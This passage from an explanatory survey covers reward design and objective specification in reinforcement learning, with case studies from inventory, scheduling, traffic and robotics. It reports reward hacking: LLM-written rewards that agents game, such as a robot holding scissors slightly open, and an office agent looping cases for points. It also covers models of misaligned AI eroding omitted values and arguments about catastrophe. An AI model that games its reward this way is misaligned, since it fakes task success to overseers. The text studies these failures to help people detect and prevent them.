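| Problem | Versions tested | Average optimality gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One shop, customers wait for missing items | 24 | 0.03 |
| One shop, missed sales are lost | 16 | below 0.25 |
| A chain of four locations | 16 | 0.35 |
| One distribution centre and 3 to 10 shops | 24 | at most 0.15 |

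For six versions of the lost-sales problem, Alvo and colleagues compared their results with those that other researchers had published for A3C, an actor–critic algorithm. The best of about 250 training set-ups for A3C had gaps of 3.0 to 6.7 per cent from the optimum. The worst of 12 set-ups for the gradient method had a gap below 0.25 per cent in all six versions, and the published optimum was not precise enough to detect a smaller one. For a single shop, the gradient method usually came within 1 per cent of the optimum in under 10 minutes of training. Alvo and colleagues did not run A3C themselves, and they expect that other algorithms could also solve these fairly simple problems with enough effort, so the gradient method's main advantage here is reliability.

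The method was less reliable in the problems with several locations. Some runs went badly, so the table reports the best of three for each version. A gradient of the measured cost can also only account for costs that fall within the measured period. With a distribution centre, policies trained on 50 periods became noticeably more expensive when the simulation ran longer, and the researchers had to train on 100.

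Restricting the class of policies helped in another of their experiments. One network treated every shop separately, while another used the same parameters for all the shops, plus a short summary of the whole system. With 20 to 50 shops, the shared network did better after training on the demand histories of 4 products than the unrestricted network did after training on 256. The shops faced similar decisions, whereas the scoring rule for offices had shared its weights between parts of a process that needed different treatment.

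### When decisions are all or nothing

Smoothness is the condition that business processes most obviously violate. A small change to a parameter usually leaves the clerk's order unchanged, but at some point it reverses the order, and the mean cycle time jumps from 5 hours to 7. The slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so it doesn't show which way to change the parameter to improve the result.

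For the shops, Alvo and colleagues treated orders as continuous and rounded them to whole items afterwards, which changed costs by less than 1 per cent on average. They left out fixed charges per order because these make the cost jump as soon as a shop orders anything. The problem can still include limits on the total ordered, provided the policy meets them smoothly. For example, if two shops ask for 50 items each and the warehouse has 60, the policy can scale both requests down to 30.

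Rounding doesn't help when the decision is which employee takes which case. Che, Dong and Namkoong (2024), in *Differentiable Discrete Event Simulation for Queuing Network Control*, smooth the events in a simulated queueing network so that software can calculate gradients. In a range of scheduling and admission problems, their method needed 50 to 1,000 times less simulated experience than leading reinforcement learning methods. Smoothing can make the gradients slightly wrong, but theirs were several orders of magnitude more accurate than typical REINFORCE estimates. The six small offices are also queueing networks, so the approach may suit them.

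### Objectives that are not sums

The per-step penalty works because total cycle time is a sum over steps. Agents that learn from rewards need an objective with this property, but many objectives, such as the longest wait or the cost per sale, lack it. A direct search can still use these objectives because it can measure them as easily as an average.

Sometimes the agent only needs more memory. If the objective is to keep the longest wait in an episode short, the designer can penalise the agent whenever a wait exceeds the longest so far, by the amount of the excess. If cases wait 3, 5 and 4 hours, the penalties are 3, 2 and 0, which add up to the longest wait, 5. The agent must be able to observe the longest wait so far, because a 4-hour wait brings a penalty of 1 if the longest so far is 3 hours and none if it is 5.

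Fairness between users can be harder to optimize because the best policy may have to choose at random. *Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards* (Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2019) describes a system with one state in which a scheduler shares a resource between two users. Suppose each user receives 1 unit in every time slot the scheduler gives them, and the objective is the smaller of their two long-run averages. A policy that always makes the same choice in the same state serves only one user, so it scores 0. A policy that serves the first user with probability p and the second otherwise gives averages of p and 1 − p. The smaller average is highest at p = 0.5, where the policy scores 0.5.

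No reward that depends only on the state and action can single out this policy. If serving the first user earns a and serving the second earns b, the average reward is

ap + b(1 − p)

This is linear in p, so it is highest at one end, where one user gets everything, unless a equals b. Then it is flat, and the fair policy ties with all the unfair ones. A scheduler that records which user it served last could alternate between users instead of choosing at random, but then the system has more than one state.

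The definition of fairness also affects the answer. Suppose the second user has a weak signal and receives only half a unit per slot:

| Objective | First user's share of slots | First user's average | Second user's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Highest product (proportional fairness) | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Highest minimum | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Standard methods such as Q-learning rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a decision into an immediate reward and the value of the next state. For a fairness objective, the right decision also depends on the past. If the first user has had every slot so far and only one remains, the second user should get it, whatever the current state.

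Agarwal and Aggarwal avoid this problem by choosing how often the policy should take each action in each state. Each user's average reward is a linear function of these frequencies. If the objective is concave, which roughly means that extra reward is worth less to users who already have plenty, finding the best frequencies is a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. Dividing each action's frequency in a state by the total for that state gives the policy's action probabilities. The method needs a manageable number of states and the transition probabilities, which their algorithm estimates as it runs.

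For larger problems, they use policy gradients with a neural network. By the chain rule, the gradient of the objective is a weighted sum of the gradients of the users' average rewards. Each user's weight is the rate at which the objective rises as that user's average increases. Under proportional fairness, the objective is the logarithm of the product of the averages, so each weight is 1 divided by the user's current average. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.2, the weights are 1.25 and 5, so the next update favours the second user. At any one update, the weighted sum of the users' rewards looks like an ordinary reward, but the weights change during training. In a simulation of several roads merging into one lane, this method shared the delays more fairly than a deep Q-network or a rule that serves the longest queue first.

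A designer must also choose the period over which to measure fairness. If the scheduler tosses one coin each morning and serves the winner all day, both users have an expected average of 0.5. The policy is fair by that measure, but every day one user gets nothing. To prevent this, the objective has to be the expected value of the lower of the two users' averages for each day, which is zero under this policy.

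### Learning a reward from the overall score

Ratios cause a similar problem. If an advertiser spends $10 on one sale on Monday and $10 on ten sales on Tuesday, the daily costs per sale are $10 and $1, which average $5.50. The actual cost per sale over both days is $20/11, or about $1.82. Adding up daily ratios therefore gives the agent the wrong target.

*Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Weng and Tan, 2023) proposes a general method for such objectives. The algorithm, LR4GPM, first trains a network to assign a reward to each step so that the totals predict the overall score of a set of episodes. It then trains a policy on those rewards with a modified version of PPO, collects new episodes and adjusts the rewards again. The learned rewards may have several components, which a second learned function combines to predict the score.

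This brings back an approximate reward, but the algorithm keeps correcting it against the real score near the current policy. At the end of each round of policy training, it also creates several candidate policies and keeps the one with the best real score.

One test used the scoring formula from a 2020 competition in simulated driving:

0.4 × safety × (1 − time used) + 0.1 × lane keeping + 0.5 × distance covered

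Each term is a fraction between 0 and 1, averaged over episodes. Because the formula multiplies safety by time saved, speed adds less to the score of a policy that often crashes. LR4GPM scored higher than PPO agents trained on the hand-written rewards of the competition's winner and runner-up. A version that learned a single reward did worse, and so did a REINFORCE-like method that used the overall score without any learned reward. That method had the correct objective but only one score per episode from which to judge many decisions.

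Qian and colleagues needed several additional techniques to keep training stable, because the policy must learn while its reward changes. When they removed these techniques one at a time, performance fell. LR4GPM nearly matched PPO on three of four standard control tasks without the step-by-step rewards that PPO received. It outperformed PPO on the fourth, where those rewards were sparse.

### Noise in the measured score

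A search that keeps the policy with the best measured score tends to select partly for luck. Suppose 20 policies for the high-utilisation office all have a true mean cycle time of 18.0. After 300 episodes each, their measured means have a standard error of about 0.28. The lowest of the 20 measured means will be about 17.5 on average, although that policy is no better than the rest. Running the chosen policy again with new random numbers removes this bias. Alvo and colleagues used separate sets of demand histories for training, for choosing between policies and for the final test.

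More data also reduces the problem. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, prove a bound for policies that a retailer tests on the histories of many products. With probability 1 − δ, the measured score of every policy in a finite set is within

R × T × √(ln(2K/δ)/(2n))

of its true score, where K is the number of policies, n is the number of products, T is the number of periods and R is the range of possible rewards in one period. For a million policies, 80,000 products and δ = 0.05, the error is at most about 1 per cent of R × T. With 100 products, it could be 30 per cent. The number of policies matters much less than the number of products, because it appears inside a logarithm. The bound assumes that products are independent, so a holiday or recession that affects them all would weaken it.

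### Errors in the simulator

All these methods need a way to find out what would have happened under a different policy. The rollout algorithm is the most demanding because it has to put the simulator into any chosen state and restart it hundreds of times, which is impossible in a real office. Inventory records are easier to reuse, but only if a larger order would not have changed demand or prices.

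When an item sells out, even accurate sales records can understate demand, so a policy trained on sales alone would learn to order too little. Madeka and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, corrected for this with page views. If 5 per cent of views usually lead to a sale and 200 people view an item while it is out of stock, they add 10 items to the recorded demand.

They then trained policies on 104 weeks of data for 80,000 products and tested them on later weeks. The objective was discounted cash flow. The scores below are percentages of what a policy with perfect knowledge of the future would achieve:

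| Policy | Starting with no stock | Starting with actual stock | Starting with stock chosen by the standard rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients through the simulator | 58.39 | 74.12 | 79.27 |
| Random search | 55.92 | 76.09 | 78.06 |
| A3C | 41.59 | 67.80 | 71.20 |
| Standard rule (newsvendor) | 29.26 | 61.62 | 65.48 |
| Adjusted version of the standard rule | 47.39 | 71.17 | 74.25 |

The random search, a form of direct search, makes small random changes to a policy's parameters and moves towards those that score well. It performed almost as well as the gradient method, and better when the test began with the actual stock. Knowing the exact gradient therefore helped less here than in the textbook problems.

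The simulator assumes that suppliers deliver everything the retailer orders, and it uses predicted rather than actual delivery times. Madeka and colleagues warn that such differences from reality could cancel out the measured improvements. For example, if suppliers often deliver less than the retailer ordered, a policy that always buys too much might do better in reality than one that looks ideal in the simulator. A more exact search would not correct this, because it would optimise for the same unrealistic deliveries.

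Madeka and colleagues also tested the gradient method in a real supply chain, with 10,000 products over 26 weeks. They randomly assigned each product to the new policy or to the standard rule already in use. The new policy reduced stock by 12 per cent, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points, and revenue did not change significantly. They do not report the discounted cash flow in this trial, but similar revenue from less stock suggests that the improvement was not just a product of the simulator.

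## How rewards are designed and tested

Designers usually arrive at a reward by trial and error. They write a formula, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, change the formula and train again. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward this way (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023). The method can catch obvious faults, because the designer sees how the agent behaves. But each round tests the reward with one algorithm, one group of settings and one length of training, and the reward may fail with others.

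### Rewards for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on driving agents and studied 10 of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers. Eight teams explained how they had designed their reward, and all eight had used trial and error. Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

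In at least 13 of the 19 papers, the reward included a term for driving style, such as staying near the centre of the lane, as well as terms for outcomes. Terms for driving style can easily do harm. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

The simplest test in the review compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but the crash scored higher under seven of the nine reward functions for which Knox and colleagues could calculate returns.

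A stricter test measures how much risk a reward tolerates. It takes a certain outcome B, a better outcome C and a worse outcome A, and finds the probability p at which the certain outcome and the gamble have the same expected return:

G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

The car in Knox's lecture earned 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. If p is the probability that a trip ends in arrival rather than a crash, driving and parking have the same expected return when 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p = 5/6. Driving has a higher expected return than parking if the car completes more than five trips per crash. If each trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, the break-even rate is one crash every 55 km.

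Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as the researchers estimated for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

Knox and colleagues suggest two remedies for designers who keep the crash penalty small because a large one might teach an unskilled agent never to move. They can start from a better policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper size as the agent improves. A penalty that stays small may help the agent learn, but once the agent can drive, the reward still understates how bad a crash is.

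### What thirty practitioners did

Booth and colleagues tested reward design in a version of Singh's food-and-water environment. As before, the agent's goal is to be hungry for as few steps as possible, and it cannot eat while thirsty. Each episode lasts 200 steps. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise matches the goal exactly.

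They first tested 5,196 rewards using Q-learning at three discount factors. A reward's rank at one discount factor was almost unrelated to its rank at another, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. One reward scored at least four times as high with a discount factor of 0.8 as with 0.99. Some of this variation comes from a change in the task specification, since the discount factor affects which policy has the highest return.

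They then gave 30 people an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Most were graduate students, and all had researched, used or studied reinforcement learning. To check the final rewards, the researchers used value iteration to calculate the best policy for each and compared its score with that of the best policy for the exact reward. This isolates the specification gap because it doesn't involve a trained agent.

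When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards passed. When they were as far apart as possible, only 47 per cent did, so 53 per cent of participants wrote a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout. All the available algorithms could learn from the exact reward, but 97 per cent of participants added guidance anyway.

Booth and colleagues also report that, of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that passed in the easy layouts, 15 (68 per cent) overfitted their rewards. For each of the 15, an earlier reward did clearly better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant tried a reward that gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode with a deep Q-network, then submitted one that gave 0.2.

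The threshold for "clearly better" was only 4 steps per 200-step episode, and the test used the researchers' algorithms and settings instead of the participants' own. The 68 per cent is therefore evidence that many rewards did not transfer well, not that they failed in the setting participants designed them for.

The researchers trace much of the misdesign to how people read a reward. Most participants (83 per cent) treated it as a verdict on a single state or action, while the algorithm adds rewards up over time. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and chose these values:

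| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

Suppose the food is 9 steps from the water. On a lucky trip, the agent walks there without getting thirsty (9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points), eats for about 10 steps (10 points) and walks back thirsty (−9 points). It earns about 3.7 points in 28 steps. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it can earn up to 8.4 points in the same time, although it is hungry throughout. With the food only 3 steps away, the agent earns 7.9 points in 16 steps on a lucky trip, which is more than it would earn by drinking, so a designer who tested only that layout might not notice the fault. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

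### Testing a scheduling reward

Similar tests work for an office. Suppose a manager wants a low mean cycle time, and an engineer writes a reward of 1 point whenever a clerk starts a case, plus 10 points if the case finishes within 4 hours or 2 points if it finishes later. There is no discount, and the agent may return an unfinished case to the queue. The engineer first compares four simulated runs with the same four cases:

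| Run | Cycle times (hours) | Mean cycle time | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 4 | 28 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 12 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 12 | 6 | 36 |
| D | 5, 7, 8, 12 | 8 | 12 |

Run C has the highest return but only the third-best cycle time. Similarly, the reward 1/(1 + CT) ranked cycle times of 1 and 10 above two cycle times of 5. Runs B and D have equal returns because a case that misses the deadline gets the same reward however late it finishes.

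To test how the reward treats risk, the engineer imagines two clerks. One would finish a case in exactly 5 hours, and the other would take 4 hours with probability p and 20 hours otherwise. Under the objective, the clerks are equally good when 5 = 4p + 20(1 − p), so the second is better only if p is above about 94 per cent. Under the reward, they are equally good when 3 = 11p + 3(1 − p), which gives p = 0, so the second is better if there is any chance of finishing in 4 hours.

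Next, the engineer writes some bad policies by hand. One that does nothing earns 0, so the reward passes that test. Another starts the same case and returns it to the queue every six minutes. It earns 80 points in an eight-hour day without finishing anything, while finishing all four cases on time would earn 44.

Loopholes are harder to imagine in a complicated simulator. Knox and colleagues suggest looking for odd behaviour in trained agents, then changing a recorded run just enough to remove that behaviour. If the original run has a higher return than the improved one, the reward function probably has a loophole.

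Suppose the engineer now removes the point for starting a case and trains an agent. During training, the engineer measures both the return and the mean cycle time, and does the same for first-in-first-out:

| Policy | Return per 100 cases | Mean cycle time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| First-in-first-out | 640 | 6 |
| Agent early in training | 440 | 9 |
| Agent midway | 680 | 5 |
| Agent at the end | 760 | 7 |

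Early in training, the first-in-first-out rule beats the agent on both return and cycle time, so the agent has not yet learned to match the return of a simple rule. More training or a better algorithm may help. Between the middle and the end of training, the return rises but the cycle time gets worse, so the reward function wrongly scores the final policy above the mid-training one.

| Test | Failure that suggests a specification gap | Failure that suggests a learning gap |
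|---|---|---|
| Rank a few runs | Return and objective disagree | – |
| Find the point of indifference | The reward accepts too much or too little risk | – |
| Try an idle or looping policy | The bad policy has a high return | – |
| Plot return and objective during training | Return rises while the objective gets worse | Both stay poor |
| Compare with a simple rule | The rule has a lower return but does better on the objective | The rule does better on both |
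| Train with other algorithms or settings | – | Results differ widely |

These signs are not conclusive. The policy that maximizes a hackable reward can still be the right one, and an agent that misses a higher return may do better on the objective as a result. On small problems, an engineer can settle the question by calculating the best policy for the reward and scoring it on the objective, as Booth and colleagues did.

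The engineer should also test the agent on problems unlike those used in training. *RESCHED* (2026) compares several rewards for the job-shop scheduler it presents. Agents trained with a reward based on the change in makespan after each action did slightly better on unfamiliar artificial problems than agents trained with one based on an estimated lower bound of the makespan, but much worse on public benchmarks. Without a discount, the changes add up to the final makespan minus its starting value, so checking how the reward ranks finished schedules would not have revealed this weakness.

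### Scoring the agreement

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the ranking test into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some runs, and a program ranks the same runs by return. The score is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, Q the number in opposite orders, X the number tied only by return, and Y the number tied only by the person. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other.

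The objective can rank the office's four runs in place of the person. The objective and the return order three pairs the same way and two pairs in opposite ways, and the remaining pair has equal returns, so the score is 1/√(6 × 5) = 0.18. The score does not depend on the size of a mistake, so it would be the same if the mean cycle times differed by minutes instead of hours.

Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the score as long as the compared runs have the same distribution of starting states. The score also depends on the discount factor, so it can reveal a fault that isn't apparent from the reward formula alone.

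Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, using the food-and-water environment. The participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 runs and chose between pairs of reward functions. They chose the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when given only the formulas, 93 per cent when also given the coefficient, and 95 per cent when a chart was added. The coefficient also reduced their reported workload from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale.

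The researchers took the "expert" ranking from the task's objective, which they also used to judge the agents, so the ranking contained no human mistakes. A real expert would also need time to rank the runs. Twelve runs were enough here, as the scores from them closely matched those from 1,200, but the runs have to show varied behaviour.

In a harder task, from *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven practitioners chose eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. They saw 15 pairs of landings, chosen at random from 148 pairs that an expert had judged. All eleven could see the return of each landing, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. Those six participants also reported a 30 per cent lower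 workload. The standard errors of the two landing rates were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. The researchers therefore also developed a version of the coefficient that a program can maximise by gradient methods. It averages y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)) over all pairs, where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns and y is 1 if the expert preferred the first run and −1 otherwise. The average changes smoothly with the weights, unlike a count of pairs. In three standard simulations, rewards learned this way did at least as well as those learned with the usual method.

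### Repairing a faulty reward

A low coefficient shows that a reward is faulty but does not correct it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* automates the correction. People supply the original reward, a reference policy (such as an office's current rule) and comparisons between runs. The method then repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Ask people to compare its runs with runs of the reference policy.
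3. Train a neural network to add a correction to the original reward at each step, so that the returns match people's answers.

If the original reward ranks a pair of runs correctly, the method is designed to leave both runs' rewards unchanged. If it ranks them wrongly, the method tends to lower the worse run's reward rather than raise the better run's. This suits loopholes, where the original reward is too high. In the office, comparing a day of endless restarts with a day of first-in-first-out could teach the network to cancel the points for restarting.

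In four simulations, including Pan's traffic, pandemic and insulin problems, the repaired rewards produced better policies than the reference and matched or beat every alternative method. In all but the traffic problem, the method reached good policies with fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch required. In the insulin problem, however, training much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

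A program used the true reward to simulate all the human answers. A real doctor comparing two insulin runs would have to judge 20 days of treatment in each. The method also relies on training to show which behaviour the reward encourages. If training fails, people may correct the reward for behaviour it never encouraged.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can take over much of the trial and error in reward design. In the Eureka system, a model reads a task description and the simulator's code, then writes code for several reward functions. Eureka trains an agent on each, keeps the reward whose agent does the task best, and gives the model statistics from training so that it can write improved versions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round for a robot that has to press a button. The best of eight rewards led to 89 per cent success and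 the worst to none.

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted two kinds of failure among the rewards that Eureka and a later system, URDP, wrote for 20 simulated robot-hand tasks. In failed learning, both return and success stayed near zero. In gaming, the agent earned a high return but failed the task.

| System | Failed learning (%) | Gaming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2 | 10.4 |
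| URDP | 12.6 | 4.7 |

In one case of gaming, a robot that had to open a pair of scissors held them slightly open and kept collecting reward. Gaming is evidence that a reward is badly specified, but failed learning is more ambiguous because the reward may be hard to learn from, badly specified or both. The rates cover all the rewards the systems generated, including those they would have discarded, so they don't show how often the final reward fails.

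Yang and colleagues address this by training agents with many different reward weights, estimating which terms affect success, and telling the model to leave out the rest. They tested the resulting rewards on recordings of people controlling a real robot. In 96.5 per cent of pairs, the successful attempt had a higher average reward than the failed one. For rewards written without this information, the figure was 53.9 per cent, hardly better than chance.

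In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) automatically compare the agent's mean return with its success rate. If the mean return exceeds 0.5 but the agent succeeds in fewer than 20 per cent of episodes, the program warns the language model that the agent may be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. If both figures are below 0.1, it warns that the guidance may be too weak. The model can revise its reward up to three times.

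A PPO agent that had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time without guidance and 97.6 per cent of the time with revised rewards. But in a task that involved avoiding lava, the model's first rewards reduced the success rate from 64 to 38 per cent, and revising them raised it only to 54 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also trained several agents on each of several rewards for the key task. Differences between the rewards accounted for an estimated 96 per cent of the variation in success, with an uncertainty range of 66 to 100 per cent. A designer who sees this pattern should change the reward before the training settings, although the pattern does not show whether the poor rewards are misaligned or just hard to learn from.

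It is less clear that the automatic warnings caused the improvement. Much of the improvement remained when the model received only a fixed list of common mistakes. When the first attempt also had this list, revising it brought no statistically significant benefit in any of six comparisons, after correcting for the number of tests. Writing four rewards and choosing among them was also competitive.

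*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* similarly found that only 4 of 30 design choices in such systems clearly helped. It also shows the danger of selecting rewards by a benchmark score. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well, so a system that uses only the score would count it as a success. But at one point the policy pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

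### Starting from the objectives

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes that people list what they want before anyone writes a formula. They then ask why each item matters until they reach aims that matter in themselves. For example, an office manager might want busy clerks because they shorten the wait. The manager would then list the shorter wait instead of busy clerks, which would rule out a reward for keeping clerks busy.

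The next step is to find measurable quantities for these aims and draw a diagram of which quantities affect which others. An algorithm then picks the cheapest set of quantities that covers all the aims. It may replace a quantity with its causes, which needs care because the agent may then earn reward for the means instead of the outcomes.

Finally, people can help set the reward's weights by answering questions about trade-offs. Suppose the reward subtracts 1 point per hour of waiting and w points per hour of overtime, where w is between 0 and 16. If the manager would accept an hour of overtime to save 8 hours of waiting, w is at most 8. Each further answer can halve the remaining range, so four answers in total can narrow it to a width of 1. With more terms, each answer rules out some of the possible combinations of weights, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the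 number of terms.

Shi and Knox present the procedure and its theory but do not test it on people. Their method treats every answer as correct, so a single mistaken answer could permanently rule out the right weights.

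## When the stated objective is also an approximation

An exact reward or a direct search closes the specification gap only for the stated objective. Neither reduces the measurement gap, which is the loss from what that objective leaves out, and better training can even widen that gap.

### The case that waits

*Balancing SRPT and FCFS via Starvation Mitigation* (Kuo, 2021) gives a scheduling example that translates easily to an office. A clerk starts with two 2-hour cases. From hour 2 onwards, a new 1-hour case arrives every hour, until the office has received 100 cases in all. Always working on the case with the least work left gives the lowest possible mean cycle time. But after the clerk finishes the first 2-hour case, a shorter case is always available, so the second 2-hour case waits until the arrivals stop.

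| Rule | Mean cycle time (hours) | Longest cycle time (hours) | Square root of the summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least remaining work first | 2.02 | 102 | 102.5 |
| First-in-first-out | 3.00 | 4 | 30.0 |
| Least remaining work first, with a limit on neglect | 2.82 | 22 | 35.0 |

Doing the second 2-hour case immediately would finish it 98 hours sooner. But the clerk never has a free hour to catch up, so the 98 later cases would each take 2 hours longer, adding 196 hours in total. An agent that learned perfectly from the running charge would therefore neglect the case, because it would lose 202 points that way and 300 by working first-in-first-out. Its specification gap and learning gap would both be zero. With 1,000 cases instead of 100, the mean time per case under this policy would fall to 2.002 hours, while the neglected case would take 1,002 hours.

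Under Kuo's compromise, the last rule in the table, the clerk does the shortest work first until some case has waited a set multiple (here 10) of the time it still needs, and then does that case. Kuo judges rules by the measure in the last column, which penalises one very long wait more than many short ones. In this example, this measure reverses the ranking and favours first-in-first-out.

Minimising the longest cycle time also has a flaw, which is that it ignores the mean. Suppose the first two cases need 100 hours each and the clerk may interrupt them. First-in-first-out still gives the lowest maximum, 200 hours, compared with 298 if the clerk does the least remaining work first. But under first-in-first-out almost every short case waits behind the long ones, so the mean is 198 hours instead of 6.

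The mix of cases also affects how much the mean leaves out. Kuo cites experiments in which fears of neglect proved unfounded when a few huge jobs made up much of the workload. A manager therefore can't tell from the formula alone whether the mean is a good enough objective.

### Long waits in traffic

Some traffic researchers now report long waits beside averages. Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, simulated 18 junctions in Colorado Springs where robot vehicles mix with human drivers. Each robot vehicle decides whether to stop or go, and the cars behind it have to follow. The researchers compared ordinary traffic lights, an earlier agent designed for efficiency, and their own agent, whose reward includes a penalty for unequal queues. These are the results with 40 per cent robot vehicles, in seconds:

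| Controller | Average wait | Wait exceeded by 1 per cent of vehicles | Longest starvation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights, no robot vehicles | 7.09 | 135.0 | 500.0 |
| Earlier agent | 6.42 | 151.1 | 437.1 |
| Agent with the queue penalty | 5.69 | 106.7 | 242.5 |

"Starvation" is the longest unbroken period in which the average wait on some approach stays above 60 seconds. Under the traffic lights, at least one approach was starved for all 500 seconds that the simulation measured.

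The earlier agent has a better average than the traffic lights, but its unluckiest drivers wait longer. The agent with the queue penalty does better on all three measures, so improving fairness did not worsen the average. The penalty may not account for all of the improvement, because this agent also receives warnings about conflicting vehicles and loses reward for ignoring them.

Adding fairness to an objective requires deciding what fairness means. *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) evaluates traffic lights by four notions of it. An egalitarian wants equal waits, while a Rawlsian (after the philosopher John Rawls) wants the worst-off driver to do as well as possible. A utilitarian accepts a few long waits if they help many others, and a Harsanyian (after the economist John Harsanyi) wants the best average outcome. In the clerk's office, a utilitarian would accept the 102-hour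 case and a Rawlsian would insist on first-in-first-out, a disagreement that data about cycle times can't settle.

### Why omitted values decline

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when leaving something out of an objective does serious harm. In its example, a system recommends content, and the total value to people is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. All four draw on users' limited attention, so the model caps the sum of their squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and engagement quality is harder but possible, so the designers tell the system to maximise those two.

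Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system starts with plenty of variety and well-being:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Well-being | Stated objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At the start, giving up a small amount of variety frees enough attention to raise revenue by seven times that amount. Once revenue has reached 7 and variety has fallen to 1, the same sacrifice raises revenue by only a seventh of that amount. The system keeps trading variety for revenue because the stated objective includes revenue but not variety.

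The model has four main assumptions. People want more of every attribute, and every attribute uses up some of the shared resource. The stated objective increases with each attribute it includes and does not depend on the others. The agent keeps increasing the objective until it reaches the maximum, or indefinitely if there is no maximum.

If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective must be at its minimum. If some variety were left, for example, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed attention to raise revenue, and get a higher score, so it would not have settled.

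This need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can become arbitrarily large under two more conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, as happens, for example, when each attribute brings less and less value for the resources it uses. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The agent then eventually makes people worse off than any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes and whatever algorithm the agent uses.

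The traffic results show a limit of this model. It describes an agent that can improve one attribute only by worsening another. The earlier traffic agent had not reached that point, since another agent shortened both the average and the longest waits. An omitted attribute can also score badly because the policy is poor.

### Three remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that three changes to the model help if people's value function and the resource limit are smooth and have diminishing returns.

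One remedy is to make the agent leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Any gain in the stated objective is then an equal gain in total value. But in the example above, the system would gain nothing, because variety and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units. It is also hard to make an agent preserve attributes that nobody has listed.

Another is to let people revise the objective at regular intervals or switch the agent off. If the agent might destroy any amount of variety for a tiny rise in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an efficient agent, which reduces omitted attributes only as far as it must to raise the named ones. People then name the attributes that currently bring the most value per unit of the resource. For small changes, a higher score then means a higher total value, and people choose again before the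 agent has moved too far. In the example, they would name revenue and engagement at the start and stop the agent midway, at a value of 20. The guarantee fails if the agent changes the world faster than people can respond.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each revision, people name only the attributes that bring the most and the least value per unit, and the agent leaves the others alone. For example, it might first trade variety for revenue until both are 5, then well-being for engagement. The agent's task is demanding because it must protect everything outside the current objective. But people need to know only what matters most and least now, while a complete objective would require them to know this for every possible state.

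### The argument for catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective will tend to cause a catastrophe, because people could not supply as much information as the paper's lower limit requires.

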